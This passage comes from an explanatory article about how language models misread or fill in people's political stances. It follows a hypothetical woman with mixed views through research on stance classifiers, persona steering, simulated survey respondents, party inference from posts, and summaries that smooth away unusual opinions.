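| F1 for "mixed" | 0 | 0.667 |
| Average F1 for all three labels | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The SemEval formula slightly favors the classifier that never recognizes a mixed view. Averaging all three labels clearly favors the other one.

A very crude system also did well on the competition's own data. It labeled every tweet about a subject "for" or "against", whichever was more common for that subject, so it treated everyone who tweeted about feminism as against it and everyone who tweeted about climate change as concerned about it. It scored 65.2 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the winning team, although it never used "neither", the correct label for 18% of the test tweets. The organizers attribute its high score mostly to pooling the subjects.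 If the score is calculated for each subject separately and then averaged, the crude system gets about 40 and the winner about 56.

Llama-4-Scout, one of the models in the German study, comes close to the imagined classifier. It had an F1 of 0.78 for solidarity and 0.62 for anti-solidarity, but only 0.04 for mixed passages. Averaging the first two would give a respectable 0.70, but Kostikova and colleagues reported each label separately, so the failure on mixed passages is visible. Even separate F1 scores don't show whether a wrong label reversed someone's view or only dropped a condition.

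### When writing style affects the label

How people write can reveal something about who they are, and a classifier may treat this as evidence of what they think. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested two features of writing, dialect and complexity, on five models that are small or old by current standards: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large.

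For dialect, the researchers compared tweets in African American English and Standard American English about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They used a program to identify the dialect. For complexity, they used posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and separate tweets about Trump and Biden. They sorted these texts into four levels with a readability formula based on sentence and word length.

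Dubreuil and colleagues measured bias with a quantity called equal opportunity (EO). For texts whose authors oppose the target, it is

EO = P(model answers "against" | group *a*) − P(model answers "against" | other groups)

They calculated EO for supporters in the same way. A value of 0 means the model recognizes the stance equally often in both groups. If a model recognized opposition to marijuana in 40% of simply written posts and 80% of the others, EO for the simple posts would be −0.4. Mistral's results on marijuana reached that size because it often missed opposition in simply written posts.

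Most of the gaps were smaller. The average absolute gap for complexity ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon, and for dialect it ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The paper's abstract reports an association between African American English and opposition to Trump, but the detailed results describe very little bias by dialect. Only 339 tweets were in African American English, and chance could produce gaps of several hundredths in a sample that small.

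The evidence on complexity is stronger, but simple and complex posts may also differ in what they argue and how directly they argue it. Giving the models a simple and a complex version of the same post would separate style from content. Mistral, FLAN and GPT-3.5 tended to read complex posts as supporting Obama, while Falcon did the opposite, so the models didn't share one stereotype.

This study's instructions allowed only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". Llama gave some other answer for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test, while GPT-3.5 almost always chose a side, and Dubreuil and colleagues praise it for being decisive. That makes sense for their data, where every text had one of the two labels, but a decisive answer for Ruth's conditional sentence would misstate her view. She also writes in short, plain sentences, which a classifier with a bias like Mistral's could treat as evidence about her politics.

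### When other people's messages affect the label

A model can also label a user differently when only someone else's message changes. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,821 Reddit conversations about the DeepSeek, Claude and Llama families of language models. In each conversation, they hid one user's final message and asked a model, usually GPT-5.2, to predict whether that user would be positive, neutral or negative about the model family after the discussion. They then rewrote the last message by another participant and asked again, leaving the user's own visible messages unchanged.

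The average prediction for the original conversations was 0.179, on a scale where negative is −1, neutral is 0 and positive is +1. Paraphrasing the other participant's message hardly changed this average (−0.007). Adding arguments intended to win the user over raised it by 0.080, and replacing the message with a persuasive meme raised it by 0.088. Zhang and colleagues report these increases as 44.8% and 49.3%, but the percentages are large because the starting average was small, and both increases are less than a twentieth of the scale's full range.

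The results were similar for 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and SpaceX's stock market listing. On nuclear energy, the added arguments raised the average from 0.077 to 0.140. The effect also depended on the model. In conversations about Claude, the same kind of rewriting shifted Qwen3.5-Plus's average by 0.302 and GPT-5.2's by 0.113. Individual labels were less stable than the averages. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the instructions or made the model's answers more random, 7% to 14% of the labels changed.

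A changed prediction may be correct, because the model's instructions were to consider how the discussion might influence the user, and people sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the real users had done so, and say that their audit measures only how sensitive the model is to context, so it is indirect evidence about misattribution. In a direct test, the model would see all of the user's messages and report only the stance the user had expressed. If someone else's message were then rewritten without changing what the user's words meant, any change in the model's answer would be a mistake.

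The difference between the two tasks matters when an assistant summarizes a group discussion. Ruth might post her view on nuclear power in a neighborhood forum and get a persuasive reply about a waste store deep underground in Finland. If she doesn't answer, the assistant could guess that the reply had settled her worry and list her as an unconditional supporter, even though her post expressed only conditional support.

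### From one text to a person's stance

People usually write about a subject more than once, and combining the labels on their posts can introduce another error. Over a year, Ruth might write that she supports nuclear power once the waste question is settled, that she opposes a reactor near her town because there's still no waste site, and that Finland was right to build reactors. A classifier could label these posts "favor", "against" and "favor". A majority vote would make her a supporter, and an average of +0.33 would make her a lukewarm one. A reader would probably find the same firm view in all three posts, that a country should build reactors if it has somewhere to put the waste.

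Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that a stance fundamentally belongs to a person, and that researchers have concentrated on single messages mainly because information about users is hard to get. They say most studies define stance loosely or not at all. Methods that use information about a message's author tend to rely on what is easy to collect, such as follower counts and retweets, and rarely consider beliefs or values. Few datasets combine labels for users with much information about them, and data that records the same users' stances at regular intervals is lacking. One review they cite found that only 15% of the studies or datasets it covered were in languages other than English.

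Their research agenda has four parts:

1. **Psychology:** study which beliefs, attitudes and other traits affect how people form and express stances.
2. **Data:** build datasets with more information about users, more languages and topics, and repeated observations of the same people.
3. **Tasks:** predict stances on targets that a model hasn't seen before, and study communities of people who share a stance.
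4. **Models:** give language models better context, correct their known biases, and have them produce justifications for their labels.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also note that attitudes differ in how certain people are, how important the issue is to them and whether they regard it as a moral question, none of which is recorded by a label such as "favor". Better data on these points could reduce flattening, and repeated observations could show when a person has changed their mind.

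Predicting stances on new targets can lead models to fill in views that users haven't stated, and some methods already classify users by their resemblance to other people. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe one that grouped Twitter users by their tweets, hashtags and the accounts they retweeted. Among the 500 or 1,000 most active users, 98% were in a group that matched their stance. Very active users are probably the easiest to classify this way, and someone who retweets people from both camps would be much harder to classify.

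It is easy to infer a whole political leaning from a person's stances without noticing. Daffara and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes call sorting texts into two ideological camps "stance detection". A record of Ruth's views should include the target, the date and any condition with each label. Without them, "favor, against, favor" could equally describe someone who had changed their mind twice.

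## Opinions the model fills in

Ruth has never mentioned gun control, but an assistant asked for her view on it could easily supply one. A language model learns to continue text, and in its training text certain opinions tend to follow certain descriptions of people. After the word "conservative", a sentence opposing new gun laws becomes more likely and one supporting them less likely, so the model can fill in the opinion without an explicit rule about conservatives. The same association can also make the model less likely to reproduce a view the person did state, if few people who fit the description would state it.

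Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to imitate a person, by writing in that person's voice or answering a survey as them. This is only indirect evidence about how assistants read their users, because a model told to play a conservative has to make up opinions, whereas an assistant doesn't have to guess Ruth's view on guns. But imitation shows which opinions a model attaches to a description, and what happens when the instructions include an opinion that the description makes unlikely.

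### Liberals who want a bigger military

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, described invented people, or personas, to seven models that are now long out of date. Most personas combined a label, such as "political liberal", with a stance on one issue. They called a persona congruous if the label makes the stance more likely in survey data, and incongruous if the label makes it less likely, as with a liberal who supports more military spending.

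The 60 stances came from Pew surveys, with 20 each on politics, race and gender. Liu and colleagues chose the stances that most divided liberals from conservatives, Black from white Americans, and women from men. They combined each stance with each of the two labels in the pair, and also used it with no label. For each persona, the models wrote 50 statements that such a person would agree with and other people would not. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting either the assigned stance or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance. GPT-4's classifications closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

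| Subject | No label | Congruous label | Incongruous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between congruous and incongruous personas averages 9.7 percentage points across the three subjects. The gap can't be due to some stances being harder to write about, because every stance appears in all three columns. Adding a label that fitted the stance made almost no difference, since the models could already write from the stance alone. But a clashing label lowered the political score by nearly 16 points, even though the instructions still stated the stance. Similarly, an assistant might report Ruth's support for public insurance correctly until someone adds "conservative" to her profile.

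Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from the label. Most liberals agree with certain statements, so a model given the label "liberal" tends to produce those statements, even for a liberal who disagrees. The models probably did worst on political personas because labels and stances can conflict most sharply in politics. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at least 98% on every kind of race and gender persona and 100% on congruous political ones, but only 83.5% on incongruous political ones. The weakest model on incongruous political personas, a small version of Tulu 2, scored 63.8% on them, compared with 90.0% on congruous ones.

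The models' own political leanings explain little of this misattribution. Liu and colleagues also gave each model the original survey questions and recorded which side its answers favoured. The models were easier to steer towards that side 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Removing a model's political slant therefore might not stop it from reversing the views of incongruous personas.

Some failures in this test were not clear reversals. GPT-4 had to assign each statement one of two opposite stances, and when human raters disagreed with its choice, the statement was often barely related to the issue or mentioned both sides. The scores also don't measure the conditions or reasons attached to a stance. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, but its statements for a given persona were much more alike than other models' were, so it may have followed the stance while oversimplifying the person.

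Many people hold some views that don't fit their political label. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

### Real respondents with unexpected answers

Researchers can also test models on people who exist. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, used respondents to Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular national survey. They define incongruity by comparing a person's answer with those of people who have the same backstory, such as a political label and an income. For a backstory B and a question q,

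p(r) = Pr(Y = r | B, q)

is the probability that such a person gives the answer r. An answer is incongruous if this probability is low but the answer is still the person's own. One of their examples is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the stability of the electricity grid.

By this definition, 61% of the 9,106 cases in the full dataset are incongruous. The figure is high because Chu and colleagues count an answer as incongruous whenever it differs from the group's most common one. If a group splits 40%, 30% and 30% over three answers, 60% of its members count as incongruous, though none of them is unusual in the way Ruth is. The classification also relies on some stereotypes. One prompt describes a conservative respondent as "strongly incongruous", and the evidence it lists includes not expecting to have more children, which is also true of many older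 conservatives.

Chu and colleagues' method, QuirkyMind, trains a model in three stages:

1. It converts the backstory into a short numerical summary, which the model receives along with the full text.
2. It takes the model through the person's answers to a series of questions. One part of the training pulls the model's internal representation of the person towards each answer they gave and away from the other options. Another part teaches the model to put the answer into words.
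3. It adds a small set of trainable weights for the final task, such as choosing an answer to a new question.

The training in the second stage minimizes a quantity called a contrastive loss:

L = −log [exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′))]

Here r is the person's real answer, the sum runs over all the options r′, and s measures how close each option is to the model's representation of the person. The loss is small only if the real answer is closer to that representation than the alternatives are. This holds even when few similar people would have given that answer.

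The test used three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and respondents who were not in the training data. In this table, the first number in each pair is the accuracy with only a prompt, and the second is the accuracy with QuirkyMind:

| Subject | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 13.8 → 48.4% | 13.8 → 30.8% | 13.8 → 47.2% |
| Religion | 19.2 → 18.5% | 12.3 → 17.8% | 14.7 → 17.8% |
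| Social issues | 25.8 → 33.9% | 28.2 → 36.7% | 31.8 → 35.4% |
| Science | 31.4 → 33.1% | 31.2 → 34.0% | 31.2 → 35.3% |
| Journalism | 24.5 → 40.0% | 24.5 → 38.2% | 24.5 → 42.1% |
| Methodology | 27.4 → 49.1% | 49.1 → 44.1% | 16.8 → 34.8% |
| Global affairs | 59.4 → 62.1% | 37.5 → 61.8% | 59.4 → 59.7% |
| Average | 28.8 → 40.7% | 28.1 → 37.6% | 27.4 → 38.9% |

The improvement in politics is the least certain, although it looks impressive. Qwen's 30.8% has a variation of ±23.2 points. Two runs that scored about 14% and 47% would produce that average and variation, so the training may have worked once and failed once. Llama's 48.4% conflicts with a breakdown in the same paper, which gives 17.9% for congruous respondents and 12.3% for incongruous ones. The overall score must lie between those two, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

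The same breakdown suggests that incongruity may not have been the main difficulty. With only a prompt, the models did almost as badly on congruous respondents, averaging about 29%, as on incongruous ones, averaging 27% to 28%. With QuirkyMind, they reached 34% to 38% on incongruous respondents and 35% to 41% on congruous ones, a slightly larger improvement for the congruous group. The method seems to have made the models better at using a person's answers in general, though they were still wrong most of the time.

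Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 of the remaining errors by cause. In 36% of them, the model drifted back to generic answers as the conversation got longer. In another 12.5%, it turned someone with conflicting views into one consistent type, for example by dropping either social liberalism or support for military spending from a person who had both. Chu and colleagues call this mode collapse and attribute it partly to training text that mostly features ideologically consistent people, and partly to QuirkyMind, which rewards consistency and may penalize real contradictions.

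A further 26.5% of the errors came from compressing the backstory into a numerical summary, which tended to keep a person's broad political orientation and lose details such as particular money worries. An assistant's stored profile of Ruth is a different kind of summary, but it could lose her details in the same way. Current assistants are far larger than these models and probably handle a short backstory much better, though Chu and colleagues didn't test any.

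### Exaggerating what sets a group apart

When a model fills in an opinion from a label, it may also make the opinion too strong. Psychologists have found that people judging a group give too much weight to whatever distinguishes it from other groups, a habit called the representativeness heuristic. A trait a is representative of a group X⁺ compared with another group X⁻ if this ratio is high:

P(a | X⁺) / P(a | X⁻)

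Red hair is representative of people of Irish descent because about 10% of them have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Someone who relies on this ratio may picture a typical Irish person with red hair, although about 90% have another color.

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) looked for this habit in six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. It used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. One question offers a scale from 1, for a government health insurance plan, to 7, for private insurance. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on each scale, and respondents had also guessed where each party stood. The models had to make the same guesses.

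They measured exaggeration with a number γ (gamma). If R and D are the average positions of real Republicans and Democrats, then

guess for Republicans = (1 + γ)R − γD

which is the same as R + γ(R − D). A γ of 0 means an accurate guess, and a γ of 1 means that the guess overshoots by the whole distance between the parties. The human respondents averaged 0.44, so they exaggerated too. GPT-4 averaged 0.89, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini both averaged 1.66. If real Republicans averaged 4.5 on the insurance question and real Democrats 3.5, these values would put Republicans at 4.94 according to people, 5.39 according to GPT-4 and 6.16 according to the other two.

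Some of the exaggeration may not be a mistake. The real positions are those of a party's supporters, but the guessing question is about the party, whose politicians and platform may well be further from the center. That can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question. However, the results varied widely by issue, and the exaggeration was smaller on a questionnaire about moral values, where Llama 3 8B even understated the differences. Jeoung and colleagues left out independents, so neither the comparison nor the measure of exaggeration includes people who reject both parties.

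Jeoung and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt. One explained the heuristic and told the model to bear it in mind, another asked for reasons, and the last showed the model its first answer, explained the heuristic and asked for a revision. To compare the prompts, they found the answer that most distinguished one party from the other in a model's replies. They then divided how strongly that answer distinguished the party by how common it was among the party's real supporters. A higher value of this ratio, which they call κ (kappa), indicates a greater risk of stereotyping.

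On the political questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the explanation, 33 with the request for reasons and 25 with the revision. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini also improved with all three prompts. But Llama 3 8B started at 11, below the 18 for real survey answers, and the explanation raised it to 17. Qwen 2.5 hardly changed. A lower κ doesn't guarantee a more accurate guess, so warning a model about stereotypes seems worth trying, but the views it then attributes to people still need checking.

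Labels that don't mention politics can also change the political opinions a model produces. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) had eight models answer a political questionnaire, first without a persona and then as people with a particular gender, ethnicity, nationality or language. On an economic scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the label "person of white ethnicity" moved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score 0.61 to the right, while no ethnic label moved Llama 4's score. How much an identity cue changes a model's answers, if at all, therefore depends heavily on the model.

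Gemini 2.0 Flash also moved 0.24 to the right when the questionnaire was in French, but describing the persona in English as a French speaker had almost no effect. The shift may come from differences between French and English text rather than from a guess about the person. Either way, the model could fill in different opinions for a user who switches languages, even if the user has revealed nothing new about their politics.

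### Simulated voters who agree with their party too often

A model could guess each of a person's opinions plausibly and still produce an implausible person. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, examined this with three American surveys. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, collected simulated answers, and compared how the answers hung together. A value of 1 in this table means that the simulated public matched the real one:

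| Compared with real respondents | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.39–1.84 | 1.56–1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 |

A simulated person's view on climate policy therefore predicted their view on veterans' health care much better than a real person's would. In this respect, the simulated public resembles Converse's candidates for Congress more than his ordinary voters. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest and strongest of the three models, did worst. However, it was tested on only one of the surveys and answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

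Bang and colleagues tried to weaken the correlations between issues by telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, giving it richer life stories, and using settings that make its output more random. The correlations fell, but mainly because the answers became less stable. Random error weakens any correlation. If two stable opinions have a correlation of 0.6, and half of the variation in each recorded answer is random, the recorded answers will have a correlation of only 0.3.

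When real respondents to one of the surveys answered the same questions again ten days later, they moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. After these remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases. When Bang and colleagues made the simulated answers as stable as human ones, most of the improvement in the correlations disappeared. This matters for people like Ruth because her views aren't random. She wants public insurance and less immigration today, and will presumably want both next week.

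Bang and colleagues propose giving each simulated person stable differences from their party. The prompt describes how closely the person follows politics, how important they consider six broad values, and which issues they are more liberal or conservative on than others who share their general politics. People who follow politics less get more of these differences. With this method, Qwen's simulated respondents changed sides in 7.4% of cases, and the correlation between unrelated issues was 1.10 times the human level. The overall pattern of correlations still differed more from the real pattern than the patterns in two samples of real people differed from each other.

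GPT-6.1 Sol benefited less. When the researchers adjusted every method to match the real answers within each party, the plain instruction about mixed views came closer to the real correlations. One reason was that GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure from the party's views to every question in an issue area, so someone described as more liberal than their party on taxes became more liberal on all the tax questions. A departure also had no effect on issues the prompt didn't name.

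The departures in these prompts are random, so they can make a crowd more realistic without representing any individual more accurately. An assistant that randomly decided Ruth disagreed with most conservatives about guns would still be filling in her view. She has already stated her departures on immigration and insurance, and an assistant should keep them issue by issue instead of storing a general note that her views are mixed.

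### Predicting answers from other answers

Two studies suggest that models may predict a person's views more accurately when given some of that person's other opinions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. For each respondent, the models received five demographic facts, the person's answers to 28 questions, and information on how the population as a whole had answered. They then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions.

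The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 52.1% of the answers exactly right. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%, and a statistical model given only the demographic facts scored 47.0%, so identity cues were almost useless for predicting individuals. A random forest that also used the 28 answers reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. The language models had no such training, so their results are respectable, although nearly half of even the best model's predictions were wrong.

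The models did best on questions closely tied to party. They averaged 67% accuracy on which party would do most to improve welfare, but 23% on where a respondent stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The second question had 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, though the random forest reached 56%. Ku and colleagues attribute the general ranking to constraint, since party largely determines some answers and leaves others open. A method that relies on that link would be of little use for predicting the views of someone who disagrees with their own party about welfare.

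Earlier research found that simulated answers vary too little, which Ku and colleagues' results partly contradict. The two most accurate language models reproduced about 85% of the real spread of answers, compared with 72% for the random forest and 67% for the weakest language model. Ku and colleagues conclude that a narrow spread comes partly from predicting with limited information, since a cautious guess is usually close to the average.

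This is consistent with Bang and colleagues' finding about correlations. A simulated public can have the right number of people on each side of every issue and still group the same people together each time. If half of real voters want less immigration and half want private health insurance, a model could match both figures with a population in which the same half wants both, and nobody in that population would share Ruth's views.

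*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether language models can predict people's policy choices more accurately than a rule based only on political orientation. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro, on the right. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The "bundle rule" assumed that left-wing volunteers always chose Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always chose Bolsonaro's. The models' predictions tended to be more accurate than the rule's.

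The rule is right whenever a volunteer sides with their own candidate. A model can beat it only when the volunteer sides against their candidate or when both proposals come from the same program. At least some of the models' advantage probably came from people who disagreed with their own candidate, so a model with enough of a person's choices can learn something that a political label leaves out. But these models were specially trained on the volunteers' choices, and an ordinary assistant reading Ruth's four sentences hasn't had that training.

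### Guessing a party from posts

In all these experiments, a researcher supplied the description or the survey answers. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* comes closer to an assistant's situation because the models had to read what people had written. Its data came from 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating website, who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users who were active in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. The researchers removed the comments posted in those two forums, then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B read the users' remaining texts, many of them about subjects such as religion, music or cars. For each text, the models named the writer's party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

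A single text was weak evidence of its author's politics. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, where random guessing would get 0.5. Its F1 rose with its confidence, from about 0.5 for its least confident predictions to above 0.8 for its most confident. High confidence was associated with words such as "abortion" and "tax", but also with "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music.

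Combining a user's texts helped further. The researchers tried a majority vote, an average weighted by confidence, and a vote among only the texts with the highest confidence. The last usually worked best. On Reddit, it raised GPT-4o's score for nonpolitical writing from 0.61 on single texts to 0.80 when each user's texts were combined. On Debate.org, the gain was smaller, from 0.62 to 0.69. With explicitly political texts, the combined scores were 0.83 on Reddit and 0.75 on Debate.org.

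Pooling works for partisans because the errors on separate texts partly cancel out, leaving the party the person supports. Ruth has no such party. Suppose a model labels her remark about immigration Republican with a confidence of 5, and her remark about insurance Democratic with a confidence of 4. If Republican counts as 1 and Democratic as 0, the weighted average is 5/9, or 0.56. The researchers' procedure rounds this to 1, which labels Ruth a Republican and removes any sign that the evidence was mixed.

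Users like Ruth were largely missing from the data. Everyone had either declared a party or taken part in a partisan forum, and the models could answer only "Republican" or "Democratic". The researchers also excluded Reddit users whose comments in their forum had a negative average score, which probably removed some who often disagreed with their own side. Some of the remaining users surely held mixed views. A Democrat on Debate.org might want much less immigration. The test would still count "Democratic" as correct, without checking what the model would assume about that person's view on immigration.

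Even when a test includes users who don't fit standard political categories, a model can score well on average and still do badly with them, just as a classifier can be accurate overall and fail on mixed texts. If these users make up 5% of the total, a model can be 95% accurate and wrong about every one of them. The political personas in Liu and colleagues' experiment were half congruous and half incongruous, which made the difference easy to see. If nine in ten had been congruous, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have averaged 98.4%, and that average would not have shown that it was failing on one in six statements for the incongruous personas.

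## Summaries that lose the unusual position

An assistant that summarizes Ruth's message doesn't have to guess her opinions from a label, because they are in the text. It can still misattribute views to her, because shortening a text involves selecting what to keep, merging statements that seem to belong together, and rephrasing the result. A language model doesn't necessarily do these things one after another, but someone who compares the summary with the original can usually tell which one caused an error.

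### One paragraph, two summaries

Suppose Ruth sends a longer message:

"I'm not on anyone's side. I want immigration cut way down, because the clinics around here are already full. I also want tax-funded health insurance for everybody, including people who got here last month. Nuclear should be our main answer to climate change, but only after we settle where the waste goes. I'd march against any reactor that opened before then."

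A faithful summary might read, "You want a large cut in immigration because local clinics are full, and you want tax-funded health insurance for everybody, including recent immigrants. You want nuclear power to be the main answer to climate change, but you would oppose opening any reactor before the country decides where the waste will go. You don't take a side."

An unfaithful summary might read, "You want a secure border and health coverage for Americans rather than new arrivals. You support nuclear power. Overall, your views are moderate."

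| Step | What the unfaithful summary does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Leaves out the condition about waste | Flattening |
| Merging | Combines full clinics and health insurance into coverage for Americans only | Reversal |
| Merging | Combines several strong views into "moderate" | Averaging |
| Rephrasing | Turns a cut in immigration into "a secure border", which she never mentioned | Filling in |

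Merging is probably the hardest step to check. Ruth did mention immigrants, crowded clinics and health coverage, so someone reading quickly may not notice that she wants new arrivals covered.

The faithful summary meets the four requirements of a fair restatement, but at 53 words it is not much shorter than Ruth's 68-word message. People with conventional opinions are easier to summarize, because a reader can infer most of their views from a phrase like "a conservative on immigration, health care and energy". No such phrase exists for Ruth, so a summary with a tight word limit leaves out more of her views than of theirs.

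### Smoothing many opinions into one

Most research on how summaries lose opinions concerns summaries of what many people think. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes the opinion smoothing problem, which it credits to earlier work by Reinald Kim Amplayo and Mirella Lapata. The problem occurs when a summarizer turns varied, detailed opinions into one overall sentiment. If 60 diners love a restaurant's food and 40 hate it, "Diners found the food fairly good" describes none of them, and "Diners loved the food" leaves out the 40 who hated it.

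Smoothing out unusual views matters more when officials read a summary instead of thousands of public comments. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could make serious public debate possible on that scale, but warn that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how much summaries underrepresent those views.

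The researchers asked Americans ten questions, and 300 people answered each one in their own words, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The others were open-ended, such as how people would change tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of the opinions.

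Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six judges per summary. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and balanced the summary was and whether they would want policymakers to use it, and compared it with a second summary. Because the judges had not contributed to the text that the models summarized, a low rating for reflecting a judge's opinion could mean that the model had dropped that opinion or that no contributor had expressed it.

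The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train an automatic judge, based on a small language model called DeBERTa. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings. To combine ratings with comparisons, the researchers put both on a scale from −1 to 7 and converted each value r to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (r + 1) / 8

A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, and the top rating of 5 becomes 0.75.

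On judgments the researchers had held back, the automatic judge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. For ratings of how well a summary reflected a person's view, the judge's correlation was 0.50, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers.

The researchers then had 18 models summarize between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and the automatic judge compared each summary with every opinion it covered. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini, or about 3.4 and 4.0 on the original five-point scale. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off. When two of the models summarized 500 or 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list made no consistent difference, although the paper's introduction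 lists order bias among its findings.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower on how well they represented the writers who answered yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the five-point scale.

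The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. For example, one person thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Across all ten original questions, summaries represented these opinions worse by 0.036 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by about 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

The loss is consistent but fairly small, and the evidence for it depends on the automatic judge's scores. If the judge tends to score vague or oddly worded opinions low, there would be a gap even for a fair summary, and the random groups can't rule that out. The two methods also identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who thought they were in a minority had written that they weren't sure and wanted more data, as had many others.

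### A rare opinion and a rare combination

A minority opinion is one that few people hold. A non-fitting person may hold no minority opinions at all. Suppose 100 people divide like this:

| | Want tax-funded health insurance | Don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Want less immigration | 10 | 40 |
| Don't want less immigration | 40 | 10 |

Half of the group wants less immigration and half wants tax-funded insurance, so each of Ruth's opinions is common, but only ten people hold both. A summary that gives the split on each issue represents everyone's opinions correctly. If it instead describes two camps, one for less immigration and private insurance and the other for the opposite, it is wrong about 20 people, even though it mentions every opinion.

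Someone can also hold a rare opinion and still fit a standard political category well. For example, a person might want to end all immigration but agree with other conservatives about everything else.

Most studies of summaries test whether rare opinions survive. Protecting those opinions is worthwhile, but it won't necessarily protect Ruth, whose combination of views is rare. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* could not have tested rare combinations, because each person answered only one question. Somebody with Ruth's views, asked about either health insurance or accepting refugees, could have given a popular answer and received a high score.

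### Settling the content before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues try to prevent smoothing by deciding what a summary will report before a model writes it. They tested this on reviews of 914 films, with about 94 short reviews per film. On roughly 40% of films in the collection, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect. The method has three steps:

1. A language model records what each critic thought of the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
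2. A program considers every possible set of positive and negative verdicts on these seven aspects, 128 in all, and picks the set that disagrees least with the critics.
3. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The second step comes from belief merging, a branch of logic concerned with combining inconsistent sets of beliefs. For a set of verdicts w, the total disagreement is

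D(w) = Σ_c Σ_j |w_j − c_j|

Here w_j is 1 if the verdict on aspect j is positive and 0 if it is negative, and c_j is critic c's own score for that aspect, between 0 and 1.

For comparison, the same models read all the reviews and combined them while writing. GPT-4.1 then scored the summaries out of 10. Coverage means including the important opinions, and contrast means showing where reviewers disagreed. The first number in each pair is for combining opinions while writing, and the second is for combining them beforehand:

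| Model | Coverage | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 → 6.89 | 1.18 → 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 → 7.21 | 3.25 → 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 → 7.03 | 6.68 → 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 → 7.13 | 6.36 → 6.71 |
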